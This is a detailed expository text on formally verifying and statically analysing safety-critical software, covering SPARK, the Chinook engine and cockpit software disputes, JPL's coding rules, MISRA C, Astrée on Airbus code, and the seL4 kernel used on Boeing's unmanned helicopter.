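After the aircraft passed civil certification, the British firm Aerosystems International analysed all of its software for the ministry. Subcontractors had written the systems in different languages, so the analysts could compare error rates by language. Amey reports that, per thousand lines, the SPARK code had a tenth of the residual errors of the ordinary Ada code, which in turn had a tenth of those in the C code. Praxis published only these ratios, not the underlying counts, so readers can't tell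 how many errors remained in the SPARK code.

The ratios probably exaggerate the effect of the language. Different companies wrote different systems, so the team and the task varied along with the language. The SPARK code had also been through static analysis before, which had removed many of the errors that a second analysis would count.

Two other findings don't depend on comparing languages, although Praxis also made these public. The British analysts found significant and potentially safety-critical errors in code already certified to level A. They also found no statistically significant difference in error rates between level A and level B code. A real difference may have been too small to detect, but Amey thinks the result raises questions about MC/DC, which is mandatory only at level A.

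### Where the errors were in SHOLIS

The C-130J figures provide little evidence about proof itself. The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS), which warns a ship's crew when conditions exceed the limits for a helicopter to take off or land, provides better evidence. Praxis wrote the software for the Ministry of Defence under the 1991 standard. *The Value of Verification* has four authors, three from Praxis and one, Steve King, from the University of York, so most of this evidence also comes from the vendor. But the team recorded effort and faults throughout the project, including faults that proof had missed.

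The program had 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements, 54,000 lines of flow annotations, which the team had deliberately spread over many lines, and 20,000 lines of proof annotations. Before coding, engineers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and worked through about 150 proofs about it, mostly by hand, which filled 500 pages. The Examiner generated about 9,000 verification conditions for the code, of which 5,900 concerned run-time errors such as overflow and 3,100 functions and safety. An automatic tool proved 6,800 of these, and engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive prover.

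The project took 19 person-years, and the two kinds of proof together took 6.5% of that, or a little over one person-year. The last column of the table divides each activity's share of the faults by its share of the effort.

| Activity | Faults found | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Unit tests | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
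| Proof about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

Most of the remaining faults were found during detailed design, coding and informal testing. The order of the work affects these ratios, because proof about the specification was the first check, when many easy faults remained, while most of the proof about the code came after substantial unit testing. The counts also include clerical errors, and the team had not yet analysed how serious the faults were.

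Engineers found some of the most serious faults in the specification without any proof failing. To construct a proof, they had to work out exactly what the specification meant, and they sometimes noticed that it required the wrong thing. The proofs about the code mostly exposed run-time errors that could occur only in unlikely circumstances, but one proof revealed a path through the program that violated a condition on which the safety argument relied. A developer then put the system into a plainly invalid state by pressing a few buttons at the test installation.

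Proof also had limits. Unit tests found faults in two small but critical calculations where SPARK's model of arithmetic could not handle rounding precisely. Device drivers had no formal specification, so the engineers could only name the properties they were relying on. The compiler's optimiser had a bug, and in one place the compiler generated code that allocated memory at run time, which SPARK is meant to rule out. A team member who could read object code wrote a script to search for such allocations.

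Chapman also describes a project that added SPARK too late. Its engineers generated code with a design tool, intending to convert it to SPARK after testing. The tool had put all the program's state into global variables, and some of the generated code broke SPARK's rules. Progress slowed, the integrated system failed to meet its requirements, and the managers had to reconsider what the system should do.

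### The Chinook Mk2's engine software

The Chinook Mk2 also reached the analysts with its software already written. Its Full Authority Digital Engine Control (FADEC), made by the American company Textron Lycoming, controlled the flow of fuel to the helicopter's two engines. In a letter of September 1993, Boscombe Down, the ministry's aircraft test centre, wrote that Boeing's own hazard analysis had classed the FADEC software as safety critical and that Boeing recommended the most demanding level of the civil aviation standard. Computer Weekly published the letter in *Chinook Mk2* (2010).

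Boscombe Down was concerned about the way Textron Lycoming had qualified the software, so in July 1993 the ministry hired a contractor, EDS-Scicon, to analyse it. EDS-Scicon made 485 observations and stopped after reviewing 17% of the code. In a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1997), the defence minister John Spellar said that none of the observations was considered safety critical and that most concerned errors in the documentation. He said the work had stopped because the documentation was unsuited to this kind of analysis.

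Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods* says the contractor gave up for another reason, the number of anomalies it was finding. It also quotes EDS-Scicon's warning that a potential flaw involving the central processing unit might one day make the engine control operate incorrectly. The two explanations may describe the same problem, since analysts working from unreliable documents would record many discrepancies and make slow progress.

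Computer Weekly's *Chinook ZD576* reports that Boscombe Down had recommended rewriting the software. In October 1993 EDS-Scicon proposed a limited rewrite, which the ministry declined. The ministry paid part of the cost of new documentation that would make static analysis possible. Textron Lycoming completed the documentation in 1996, when the helicopters had already been in service for some time. Collins wrote in *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate* that the ministry's own airworthiness assessors had not approved the software when the fleet entered service.

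### Whether uncheckable meant unsafe

The ministry argued that the contractor had failed to analyse the software but had found nothing dangerous in it. Computer Weekly told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the ministry had also relied on a paper in which Textron Lycoming called the concerns misplaced.

Defenders of the helicopter could also cite its record. By November 1997 the Mk2 fleet had produced 519 incident reports, 70 of them involving the engine control. The ministry attributed 36 of these 70 to real faults in the system, 17 of them in software. In Hansard (1999), another minister, Doug Henderson, said that malfunctions of the engine-control units had caused no Chinook accidents since the type entered service. The Register's *Please shut up about the Mull of Kintyre Chinook crash* (2010) called the RAF's Chinook fleet one of the ministry's rare successes.

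The Public Accounts Committee disagreed in 2000. It was surprised that the ministry had paid for independent expert advice and then released the helicopter without following it, and it thought the ministry had done too little about the anomalies.

The number of anomalies does not show how many real faults there are. Stroud (2026), in *Experience with static analysis*, describes a widely used industrial control system on which a static analyser reported 2,462 findings. Of these, 95 looked significant to human reviewers, and they came down to eight issues worth acting on. He also describes a timer defect of the kind such tools can find. The software could read a clock while it was only half updated, which would happen about once in 20 years on one device, but every four months across 60 devices. By this standard, the 485 observations, which came from only 17% of the code, might include several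 real faults or none.

The service record is also weak evidence. According to the National Audit Office (2004), which audits government spending, RAF Odiham had 35 Chinooks, and the ministry funded about 400 flying hours a year for each. That is 70,000 hours over five years. By the same calculation as for failure-free testing, 70,000 accident-free hours would support, with 99% confidence, a claim of less than one accident in about 15,000 hours (70,000 / ln 100), far from one in a billion. The ministry had little independent evidence that the software was safe, though it could fairly say that nobody had shown it to be unsafe.

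The dispute became much more bitter after a Chinook Mk2 crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland on 2 June 1994, killing all 29 people on board. In 1995 two air marshals found the pilots grossly negligent. In 2000 the Public Accounts Committee called that finding unsustainable and said faulty software could have been a factor, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook*. In 2011 an independent review led by Lord Philip recommended that the ministry set the finding aside, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD publishes independent review of Chinook accident*. No inquiry has found that software caused the crash, and clearing the pilots did not establish another cause.

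### The eight Chinook Mk3s

The ministry was stricter with the next version. In July 1995 it decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying should have longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. The National Audit Office reported a price of £259 million and an original in-service date of November 1998. The new displays did not fit into the existing cockpit, and the budget did not cover the fully digital cockpit used in the Dutch air force's Chinooks. Boeing therefore combined old instruments and digital displays in a hybrid cockpit that no other Chinook had.

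The contract did not require the cockpit software and its documentation to be analysed to British defence standards. The ministry had expected to argue that the system was safe because it resembled the Dutch one, but the hybrid turned out to be too different. Boeing had delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001, and they met or exceeded the contract's requirements, but the ministry could not show that the flight instruments met its standards. It allowed the pilots to fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where they could steer by looking outside instead of relying on the displays. These restrictions limited the helicopters to trials.

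In a statement accompanying the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), the committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, blamed the "appalling decision" to buy the aircraft without securing access to the source code. But access alone might not have been enough. By 2004 one of the main contractors had offered to release some of the software data, and the National Audit Office still warned that analysis would be slow and expensive and might not succeed. The older cockpit software did not suit the techniques analysts would need. At that point the auditors expected the helicopters to enter service no earlier than mid-2007, at an additional cost of about £127 million.

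That date also slipped. In March 2007 the ministry cancelled its plan to make the Mk3s usable in their intended role and decided to convert them to the Mk2 standard. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters*, published in 2008, put the total cost at about £422 million, or nearly £53 million per helicopter. FlightGlobal reported that the abandoned project would have cost £85 million more, but the auditors considered it well planned and technically mature. The conversion was expected to provide usable helicopters two years sooner, though with fewer capabilities.

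The ministry kept the Mk3 helicopters out of service because it could not rule out a dangerous fault in their cockpit software, though nobody had shown that there was one. This caution also carried risks, because British forces in Afghanistan were short of helicopters. Leigh said the shortage put soldiers' lives at greater risk.

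## Bounded control flow: JPL's ten rules and Airbus flight-control code

The analysts gave up on the Chinook's engine software, which nobody had written with their tools in mind. Gerard Holzmann, who managed the Laboratory for Reliable Software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), wanted programmers to write code that tools could analyse from the start. In 2006 he proposed ten rules for safety-critical software, mainly for C. According to NASA's *Tools Ensure Reliability of Critical Software* (2011), he wanted the rules to be easy to remember and clearly related to risk, and he wanted compliance to be verifiable.

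Holzmann thought that most coding standards had little effect on what programmers wrote. Many contained well over 100 rules, some based on little more than personal preferences about spacing, and tools could rarely check them all.

### What each rule makes computable

| Rule | What a reviewer or tool can then work out |
|---|---|
| No goto statements, no jumps between functions, no recursion | Which functions can be running at once, and so the most stack memory they need |
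| A fixed upper limit on every loop | That the program finishes each task, and the longest it can take |
| No memory allocation after start-up | Total memory use before launch |
| No function longer than a printed page, about 60 lines | Whether a function is right, by reading it as one unit |
| At least two assertions per function on average | Whether conditions the programmer relied on actually hold |
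| Data declared in the smallest possible scope | Which few statements could have set a wrong value |
| Checks on returned values and on parameters | Where the program handles each error |
| Very limited use of the preprocessor, which rewrites C before compilation | What text the compiler actually receives |
| Pointers followed one step at a time, and no pointers to functions | Which data a statement changes and which function a call reaches |
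| No warnings from the compiler or from a daily static analysis | Whether today's changes introduced a new problem |

Following some of the rules makes it possible to check others. If a program calls a function through a pointer, a tool may be unable to tell which function will run, and so unable to show that the program has no recursion. The preprocessor can include or omit parts of a program depending on settings. Ten on/off settings can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different programs, and testers would have to test each one.

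A small example shows how the limits on recursion and loops work. Suppose that a flight program runs a function called step every 10 milliseconds. It reads four altitude sensors and then moves the elevator. Sensors sometimes return implausible values, so the program tries each one up to eight times:

```
for (sensor = 0; sensor < 4; sensor++) {
    tries = 0;
    do {
        reading = sample(sensor);
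        ok = plausible(reading);
        tries++;
    } while (!ok && tries < 8);
    if (ok) altitude[sensor] = reading;
    else    faulty[sensor] = 1;
}
```

Each function occupies some memory on the stack while it runs and releases it when it returns.

| Function | Its own stack use | Functions it calls |
|---|---|---|
| step | 64 bytes | read_sensors, move_elevator |
| read_sensors (the code above) | 48 bytes | sample, plausible |
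| sample | 32 bytes | none |
| plausible | 24 bytes | none |
| move_elevator | 40 bytes | limit |
| limit | 56 bytes | none |

The program has only three complete chains of calls. The one through `sample` needs 64 + 48 + 32 = 144 bytes, the one through `plausible` needs 136, and the one through `limit` needs 64 + 40 + 56 = 160. The program never needs more than 160 bytes, apart from what interrupts use. If `limit` could call `step` again, the calls would form a cycle, and the maximum would depend on how many times the program repeated it. The Air Force manual permits recursion up to a stated depth, but then someone has to show that the program stays within that depth. Holzmann's rule bans recursion, so nobody has to show this.

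The time limit can be calculated in the same way. The inner loop runs at most 4 × 8 = 32 times. If each pass takes at most 150 processor cycles and everything else takes at most 1,200, one run of step takes at most 32 × 150 + 1,200 = 6,000 cycles. At ten million cycles per second, that is 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 10 milliseconds available. Without the condition "tries < 8", a broken sensor could keep the program in the loop forever, and the elevator would stop responding. On modern processors, the time an instruction takes also depends on what ran before it, so engineers calculate the limit with specialised tools. These tools still require a limit on how many times each loop can run.

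JPL (2009) made the ten rules part of a standard for all its flight software. The standard combines them with the existing MISRA C:2004 rules and adds rules for programs that run several tasks at once, which neither set covered. It has 120 rules in six levels, with 31 in the first four. JPL expected new code to meet these 31 without a measurable effect on cost or schedule, but it acknowledged that making older code comply could be expensive. A project team that wants to break a mandatory rule has to convince experts from elsewhere in the laboratory.

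NASA introduces the rules with the loss of Mars Global Surveyor in 2006, after a software update went to the wrong memory address. None of the ten rules governs where operators load an update, so the loss shows the harm software defects can do but is little evidence for or against the rules. Holzmann reported only that early use at JPL was encouraging, and gave no figures.

### MISRA C and the F-35

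MISRA C is much longer and more widely used. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, it began when Ford and Land Rover discovered that they were each writing guidelines for C in cars. The first edition appeared in 1998, and the current one is MISRA C:2025. In *A Rationale-Based Classification*, Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2021) counted 175 guidelines in the version of the time and called MISRA C a de facto standard in several safety-critical industries. Two of the three authors belong to MISRA working groups.

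Lockheed had used SPARK for the C-130J, but later, as Lockheed Martin, it wrote part of the F-35 fighter's software in C++, a much larger language than C. The company's *Joint Strike Fighter Air Vehicle C++ Coding Standards* (2005) builds on MISRA C and adds rules for the features that C lacks. It limits a function to 200 logical lines, more than three times Holzmann's limit, and to a cyclomatic complexity of 20. For a function made of simple yes-or-no decisions, cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions plus one, so the limit allows 19 decisions.

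A function within that limit can still have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 paths to check if its 19 decisions follow one another and are independent. The standard also makes exceptions easier than JPL does. A programmer can break a mandatory rule if the project's own engineering lead and product manager approve. If the rule requires verification, the file must also record the deviation.

### Intervals and false alarms

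Airbus's flight-control software is an example of code with bounded control flow that a tool, Astrée, can analyze. The École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in 2001. It checks for run-time errors such as division by zero, reading past the end of an array, and overflow. An overflow in code reused from Ariane 4 led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996.

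Astrée uses abstract interpretation, a method that replaces the exact values in a program with a simpler description covering all of them. The simplest description is an interval. Suppose that a sensor reading x lies between 0 and 10, and the program contains four lines:

```
a = 2 * x + 5;
r = 100 / a;
d = a - x;
s = 100 / d;
```

| Variable | Interval the tool computes | True range |
|---|---|---|
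| x | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| a | 5 to 25 | 5 to 25 |
| r | 4 to 20 | 4 to 20 |
| d | −5 to 25 | 5 to 15 |
| s | alarm: d might be 0 | 6.7 to 20 |

The tool carries the interval for x through each line. Since a is at least 5, the first division is safe for every possible reading. For the lower bound of d, the tool subtracts the largest x from the smallest a and gets −5, so it can't rule out zero and raises an alarm on the last line. The alarm is false because a is small only when x is small, and d always equals x + 5, which is never zero.

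An interval may be too wide, but it never leaves out a value that can occur. If the tool raises no alarm, the program has no errors of the kinds the tool checks for. An alarm means only that there may be an error, so someone has to investigate each one. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues estimated that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines gave false alarms, clearing them by hand would take several person-years.

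Besides intervals, Astrée can also record limits on the sum or difference of two variables. Its developers call these limits octagons. Here it could record that a − x lies between 5 and 15, which would remove the alarm. Octagons take much longer to compute than intervals, so Astrée applies them only to small groups of variables that the program uses together.

Loops need another step, because a flight-control program may run its main loop millions of times and Astrée doesn't follow every pass. Suppose a variable v starts at 0 and each pass replaces it with 0.9v + 35. Astrée can try a wide interval, say 0 to 1,000, and check what one pass does to it. The result, 35 to 935, lies inside the original interval, so v can never leave that interval, however long the program runs.

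For the digital filters that smooth sensor signals, no interval works. A typical filter computes each new value X from the two before it and an input t:

new X = 1.5X − 0.7Y + t

Here Y is the value before X, and t lies between −1 and 1. If X and Y both lie between −10 and 10, the interval for the next value is −23 to 23, and it grows with every pass. The filter is in fact stable, because the extreme combinations that the intervals allow do not keep occurring. Blanchet and colleagues therefore added a description based on ellipses. For a filter of the form aX − bY + t, with t between −m and m, they showed that each pass preserves

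X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

provided that 0 < b < 1, a² < 4b and k ≥ (m / (1 − √b))². With the numbers above, k is about 37.5, and the inequality keeps X between about −14 and 14 (ignoring rounding errors, which Astrée also takes into account).

### The results at Airbus

The developers started with the flight-control software of the Airbus A340, which has 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. An earlier version had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that almost every alarm was false and use the alarms to improve the analyser. Their first analyser raised 1,200 alarms. They had reduced this to 11 by the time of the 2003 paper, and they reached zero in November 2003.

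*Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2007) gives Astrée's running time as 40 minutes on an ordinary PC, while École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives 80 minutes on a similar machine. A commercial analyser had taken three and a half days and produced 4,200 alarms. Astrée reached zero alarms on the A380 program in November 2004, after the developers added further descriptions and adjusted its settings. The program later grew to a million lines, which took 34 hours to analyse.

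These figures come from the people who built the tool, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the code belongs to Airbus. In *Astrée*, two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, gave a more detailed account of analysing another program, which had about 200,000 lines. They started with 467 alarms, and each run took about six hours. The Astrée team then added a setting that made the tool widen its intervals less often in loops, which reduced the number of alarms to 327.

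Many of those alarms came from a function that interpolates between entries in a table and divides by the gap between two neighbouring entries. Astrée had merged all the positions in the table, so it could not rule out a gap of zero. The engineers added instructions to analyse each position separately, and only 11 alarms remained.

One of the 11 alarms was genuine. The program checked that two hardware registers each held at least 25 and then divided by their sum. But it read the registers again for the division, and the hardware could have changed them in between, possibly to zero. A test would have exposed this only if the registers had changed between the two readings. Delmas and Souyris report that the number of alarms eventually reached zero, but they do not explain how they dealt with this one.

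### Why the restricted form matters

Astrée does not accept programs that use recursion or allocate memory while running. It analyses each call as if the called function's code were inserted at that point, and with recursion this expansion might never end. Without memory allocation at run time, the tool can determine exactly which variables exist at every line. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues) describes both restrictions as normal in embedded software, where engineers want strict control of memory and execution. The Airbus programmers had not adopted them for Astrée, whose developers could not ask for any changes to the code.

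The main loop is simple too. Every 10 milliseconds the program reads its inputs, computes and writes its outputs, and waits for the next clock tick. The engineers also tell Astrée how long the program can run. A ten-hour run has 3.6 million ticks, so a counter that goes up by at most one per tick can't overflow a 32-bit integer. Without this limit, Astrée would raise an alarm for every such counter.

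The results were weaker for other Airbus software that runs many tasks concurrently. *INS*, a project page from the French research agency ANR, describes a version of Astrée extended to handle such programs. After four years of development, it could analyse 1.6 million lines of Airbus code, but it still gave many alarms.

Code that a tool can analyze easily may be hard for a person to read. The Air Force forbids global variables to help its reviewers, but the A340 program had 10,000 of them. Bertrane and colleagues describe the code of another program, most of it generated from engineers' diagrams, as very regular but very difficult to interpret. Astrée's description of the A340's main loop fills a 4.5-megabyte text file. Nobody is likely to check that by reading it, so confidence in the result depends on how much people trust Astrée.

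### What zero alarms leaves open

A program without run-time errors can still move the elevator the wrong way. Astrée doesn't need a specification of what the aircraft should do, so it takes much less work to use than full proof in SPARK. But it can't show that the program meets a requirement unless engineers write that requirement into the code as an assertion.

The result also depends on information that engineers supply: the range of each sensor input, the maximum flight time and a substitute for any function whose C code is missing. Delmas and Souyris replaced the sine function with a statement that its result lies between −1 and 1. Astrée assumes that this information is correct, so a wrong range could hide a real error.

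Astrée analyses the C source code, so it can't detect errors that the compiler introduces. It also doesn't cover timing. According to Cousot, a separate tool, aiT, checks that each pass through the main loop finishes before the next clock tick.

### Whether coding rules reduce faults

Critics of coding standards object that many rules have no visible connection with faults. Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen tested this in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008) by comparing violations of MISRA C:2004 in an industrial C project with the lines that programmers had changed to fix recorded faults. The code broke 72 of the rules. Violations of only nine of these located faulty lines significantly better than chance, and violations of 29 never fell on a faulty line. Overall, more violations were associated with fewer faults. Any change to a program can introduce a new fault, so Boogerd and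 Moonen thought enforcing the whole standard might have made the software less reliable. In a larger project the following year, they found ten rules whose violations significantly predicted where the faults were.

Two projects are too few to generalize to every kind of software, and recorded faults include only those that somebody noticed. But the result for individual rules may even overstate how many are linked to faults, because with 72 rules and a 5% significance threshold, three or four would be expected to pass by chance.

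Some rules, however, exist to make analysis possible. A correct recursive function adds nothing to the fault count, but it still prevents anyone from adding up stack usage as in the example above. A study that looks for faults on the lines that break a rule can't measure how much the rule helps analysis. The Airbus results are better evidence of that benefit, but they lack a comparison, because nobody wrote the same flight-control software with recursion and memory allocation and then tried to analyze it.

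This defence covers only rules that some analysis relies on. Astrée expands every call in place, so it gains little from a limit on function length. Lockheed Martin justifies the limit on the grounds that long functions are hard for people to understand and test, which is plausible, but the standard cites no measurements. *TR24772 cross reference JSF rules* (2015), a working paper on programming-language weaknesses from ISO/IEC JTC1/SC22/WG23, classes the F-35's limits on length and complexity as matters of style. Andrew Banks, who chairs the MISRA C working group, claims more broadly in eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* that compliance makes code clearer and easier to test and maintain, and helps programmers avoid memory errors.

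Boogerd and Moonen's caution about changing code matters most for old code. Holzmann wanted programmers to rewrite any line that triggers a tool warning, even a false one, because code that confuses the tool may be hiding a real fault. Programmers can rewrite new code before most of the testing, but rewriting old code means altering a program that already works. JPL lets each project weigh the drawbacks of such changes against the risk to the mission when deciding how many of the rules to apply.

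## The seL4 kernel and Boeing's unmanned helicopter

Astrée analysed a million lines of Airbus code, but only for run-time errors. Proving that a program always meets its specification takes far more work per line, so engineers have tried to limit such proofs to a small part of the system. The best-known attempt is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the computer. In 2009, a team in Australia published a proof that seL4's C code meets its specification. Boeing later installed the kernel on an unmanned helicopter, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) hired professional hackers to attack it.

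### A mechanism small enough to analyse

The idea of a trusted computing base goes back to a US Air Force study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson reported an expert panel's conclusion that no commercial system could withstand a malicious user who knew how to program it.

The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to read, change or run something against a list of what the user may do. It must be tamper-proof, impossible for any program to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

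Honeywell's operating system GCOS III failed on all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system was running, even when the system was acting for a user. Reviewers would therefore have had to trust the operating system, which had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software. Attackers had broken into it several times.

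The panel did not think that hiring attackers, called "tiger teams", could replace analysis. The teams had broken in on every known attempt. But if a team ever failed, Anderson wrote, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result depends so much on who is on the team.

### Separation kernels

Designers who followed this advice soon had to make exceptions. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, gives the example of a program that queues documents for a shared printer. It has to run at the highest security level to read all the documents. But military rules forbid a program at that level to alter less secret files, so it can't delete an unclassified document after printing it unless the kernel exempts it from the rules. Every exempt program joins the trusted computing base, and nobody knew exactly what to prove about the kernel and these programs together.

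Rushby suggested taking the security rules out of the kernel. He imagined each component on its own computer, with cables only between components that the designer wanted to communicate. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on a single processor, giving each component an environment indistinguishable from a separate computer.

One of his examples is a device that encrypts data on its way to a network. A "red" component receives readable data from a computer, and a "black" component sends encrypted packets to the network. Most data passes from red to black through an encryption unit, but the packet headers have to bypass it. The red software is too complex to verify, so a small program called a censor checks that anything sent through the bypass looks like a header. If the kernel rules out any other path, reviewers need to examine only the kernel, the censor and the encryption unit.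 Faults in the red software could then leak only the small amount of data that can pass for a header.

A British kernel of this kind occupied only about 5,000 words of memory. Rushby also worked out what a proof of such a kernel would have to show. First, the analyst removes the permitted channels from the model, so that the components should be completely isolated. Let RED(s) be the part of the machine's state s that the red component can observe, and BLACK(s) the part that the black one can observe. Every operation that the machine carries out for red must then satisfy two equations:

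RED(operation(s)) = red_operation(RED(s))

BLACK(operation(s)) = BLACK(s)

Here red_operation is what a computer belonging to red alone would have done. The first equation means that the result for red depends only on red's own state, and the second means that red's operation changes nothing visible to black. Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

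Components that can't break this isolation need no review for the isolation claim, but they may still matter for other claims. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) therefore includes every component that performs a trusted function in the trusted computing base. He imagines a clerk with secret information who may fetch folders from an unclassified filing clerk. Using only permitted requests, the clerk can leak the secret word "ENIGMA" by asking for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders, because those numbers match the letters' positions in the alphabet.

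### What refinement means

Programs running on seL4 can reach memory, devices and one another only through capabilities, which are permissions that the kernel stores and programs can't forge. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what each kernel operation does. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code adds the exact memory layout and further optimisations.

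The scheduler, which decides which thread (a running program or part of one) gets the processor next, shows the difference:

| Level | Which thread runs next |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any thread that is ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing |
| Executable specification | A ready thread from the highest-priority queue that has one, or the idle thread if no thread is ready |
| C code | The same choice, with the queues stored as linked lists of pointers |

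The C code refines the abstract specification if everything the code can do is something the specification permits. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that links each state s of the C program to a matching abstract state σ. They then proved the following for every step the program can take:

If R(σ, s) holds and the program moves from s to s′, then the specification permits a move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

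Suppose the navigation and radio threads are ready and the camera thread is waiting for a message. The abstract specification allows the kernel to choose navigation, radio or the idle thread, so if the code chooses navigation, its choice matches an abstract step. If a bug could make the code choose the camera thread, no abstract step would match, and the team could not complete the proof.

The proof covers malicious programs, because the model lets user programs change their own memory in any way. It required more than 150 invariants, which are conditions that every kernel operation must preserve. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. Proving invariants took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification.

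If its assumptions hold, the proof shows that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows an invalid pointer. Many other properties proved about the abstract specification also hold for the C code. Secrecy needs extra care because, if a specification allows an operation to return either 0 or 1, a program that always returns one bit of somebody's password still conforms to it.

Later proofs addressed this. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the project, describes a proof of integrity, meaning that no component can change data unless the access policy allows it. Another proof established confidentiality, meaning that no component can learn about another without permission. The team also extended the chain to the object code with a tool that checks the compiler's output against the C code, so reviewers no longer have to trust the compiler.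 Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this last step for 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

### What the proof cost and what it found

| | Original code | Lines in the proof language |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | none | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 13,000 |
| Implementation | 8,700 lines of C | 15,000 |
| Proof linking the two specifications | | 110,000 |
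| Proof linking the executable specification to the C code | | 55,000 |

Klein and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on reusable tools and libraries. The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would need 6 person-years of proof, still almost three times the effort of writing it.

Klein and colleagues compared this favourably with conventional security certification, but the comparison depends on a rough rule of thumb for what certification costs per line of code. They assumed $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives $1,000 per line on its website, or $8.7 million. Heiser (2009) put the cost of the seL4 project at $6 million, so the saving is about $81 million by the first estimate and $2.7 million by the second.

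Tests and student projects had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification exposed another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors and misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was active, but one line of code checked for zero instead.

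The kernel's design made the proof easier. The programmers avoided goto statements and calls through function pointers, as Holzmann's rules require. They also kept interrupts switched off during most kernel operations, so that the proof did not have to cover a possible interruption at every point. All device drivers except the timer's run outside the kernel.

Even a small change to the code can take a long time to verify. Adding a faster way of replying to messages changed under 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the proof and took about a person-year to verify. Other changes were quicker. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify.

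### What remains unproved

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what reviewers still have to check by other means. The proofs do not cover about 340 lines of assembly language (on ARM processors) or about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. They assume that the hardware works, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets devices write to memory without going through the processor. The British kernel that Rushby described avoided this last problem by excluding direct memory access.

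Many copies of seL4 also lack some or all of the proofs. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warned that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel, and that even a verified kernel does not isolate programs if the system around it is badly designed. In 2024 the seL4 Foundation counted 18 verified configurations out of 32. Its *Verified Configurations* shows that the proofs differ between configurations. On 64-bit x86 processors, for example, they cover functional correctness (conformity to the abstract specification) but not integrity or confidentiality. The Foundation reports that the 64-bit Arm version gained its confidentiality proof in 2026. In its *Development Roadmap*, it expects the C proof of a version with better control over processor time in the third quarter of 2027.

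The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels. A program's memory use changes what the processor's cache holds, which affects how quickly the next program can reach its own data. By measuring these delays, the next program may be able to infer something about the first. Researchers are developing "time protection" to prevent this. Sison's September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*, still listed formal verification of new mechanisms among the next steps.

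The proofs also apply only to a kernel that runs on one processor core. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, added this qualification to the claim that seL4 is the world's most highly assured kernel. If two cores run kernel code at once, one can change data while the other is using it, and the proofs do not cover this case. The proposed solution is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, but its verification was still only planned in 2024.

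### Rebuilding the Little Bird

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested seL4 on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. The aircraft has two main computers. The flight computer controls the aircraft, and the mission computer communicates with the ground and handles the camera. At the start, the mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux.

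Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that a red team of hired attackers broke into the original software within an hour. The team exploited configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, it then easily moved on to the flight computer and so gained control of the whole system.

Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding, in stages. They first put the existing mission software and Linux into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into isolated parts and restrict communication between them. They then rewrote the most critical parts, including the software that authenticates commands, to run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine, and the engineers assumed that an attacker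 could take it over.

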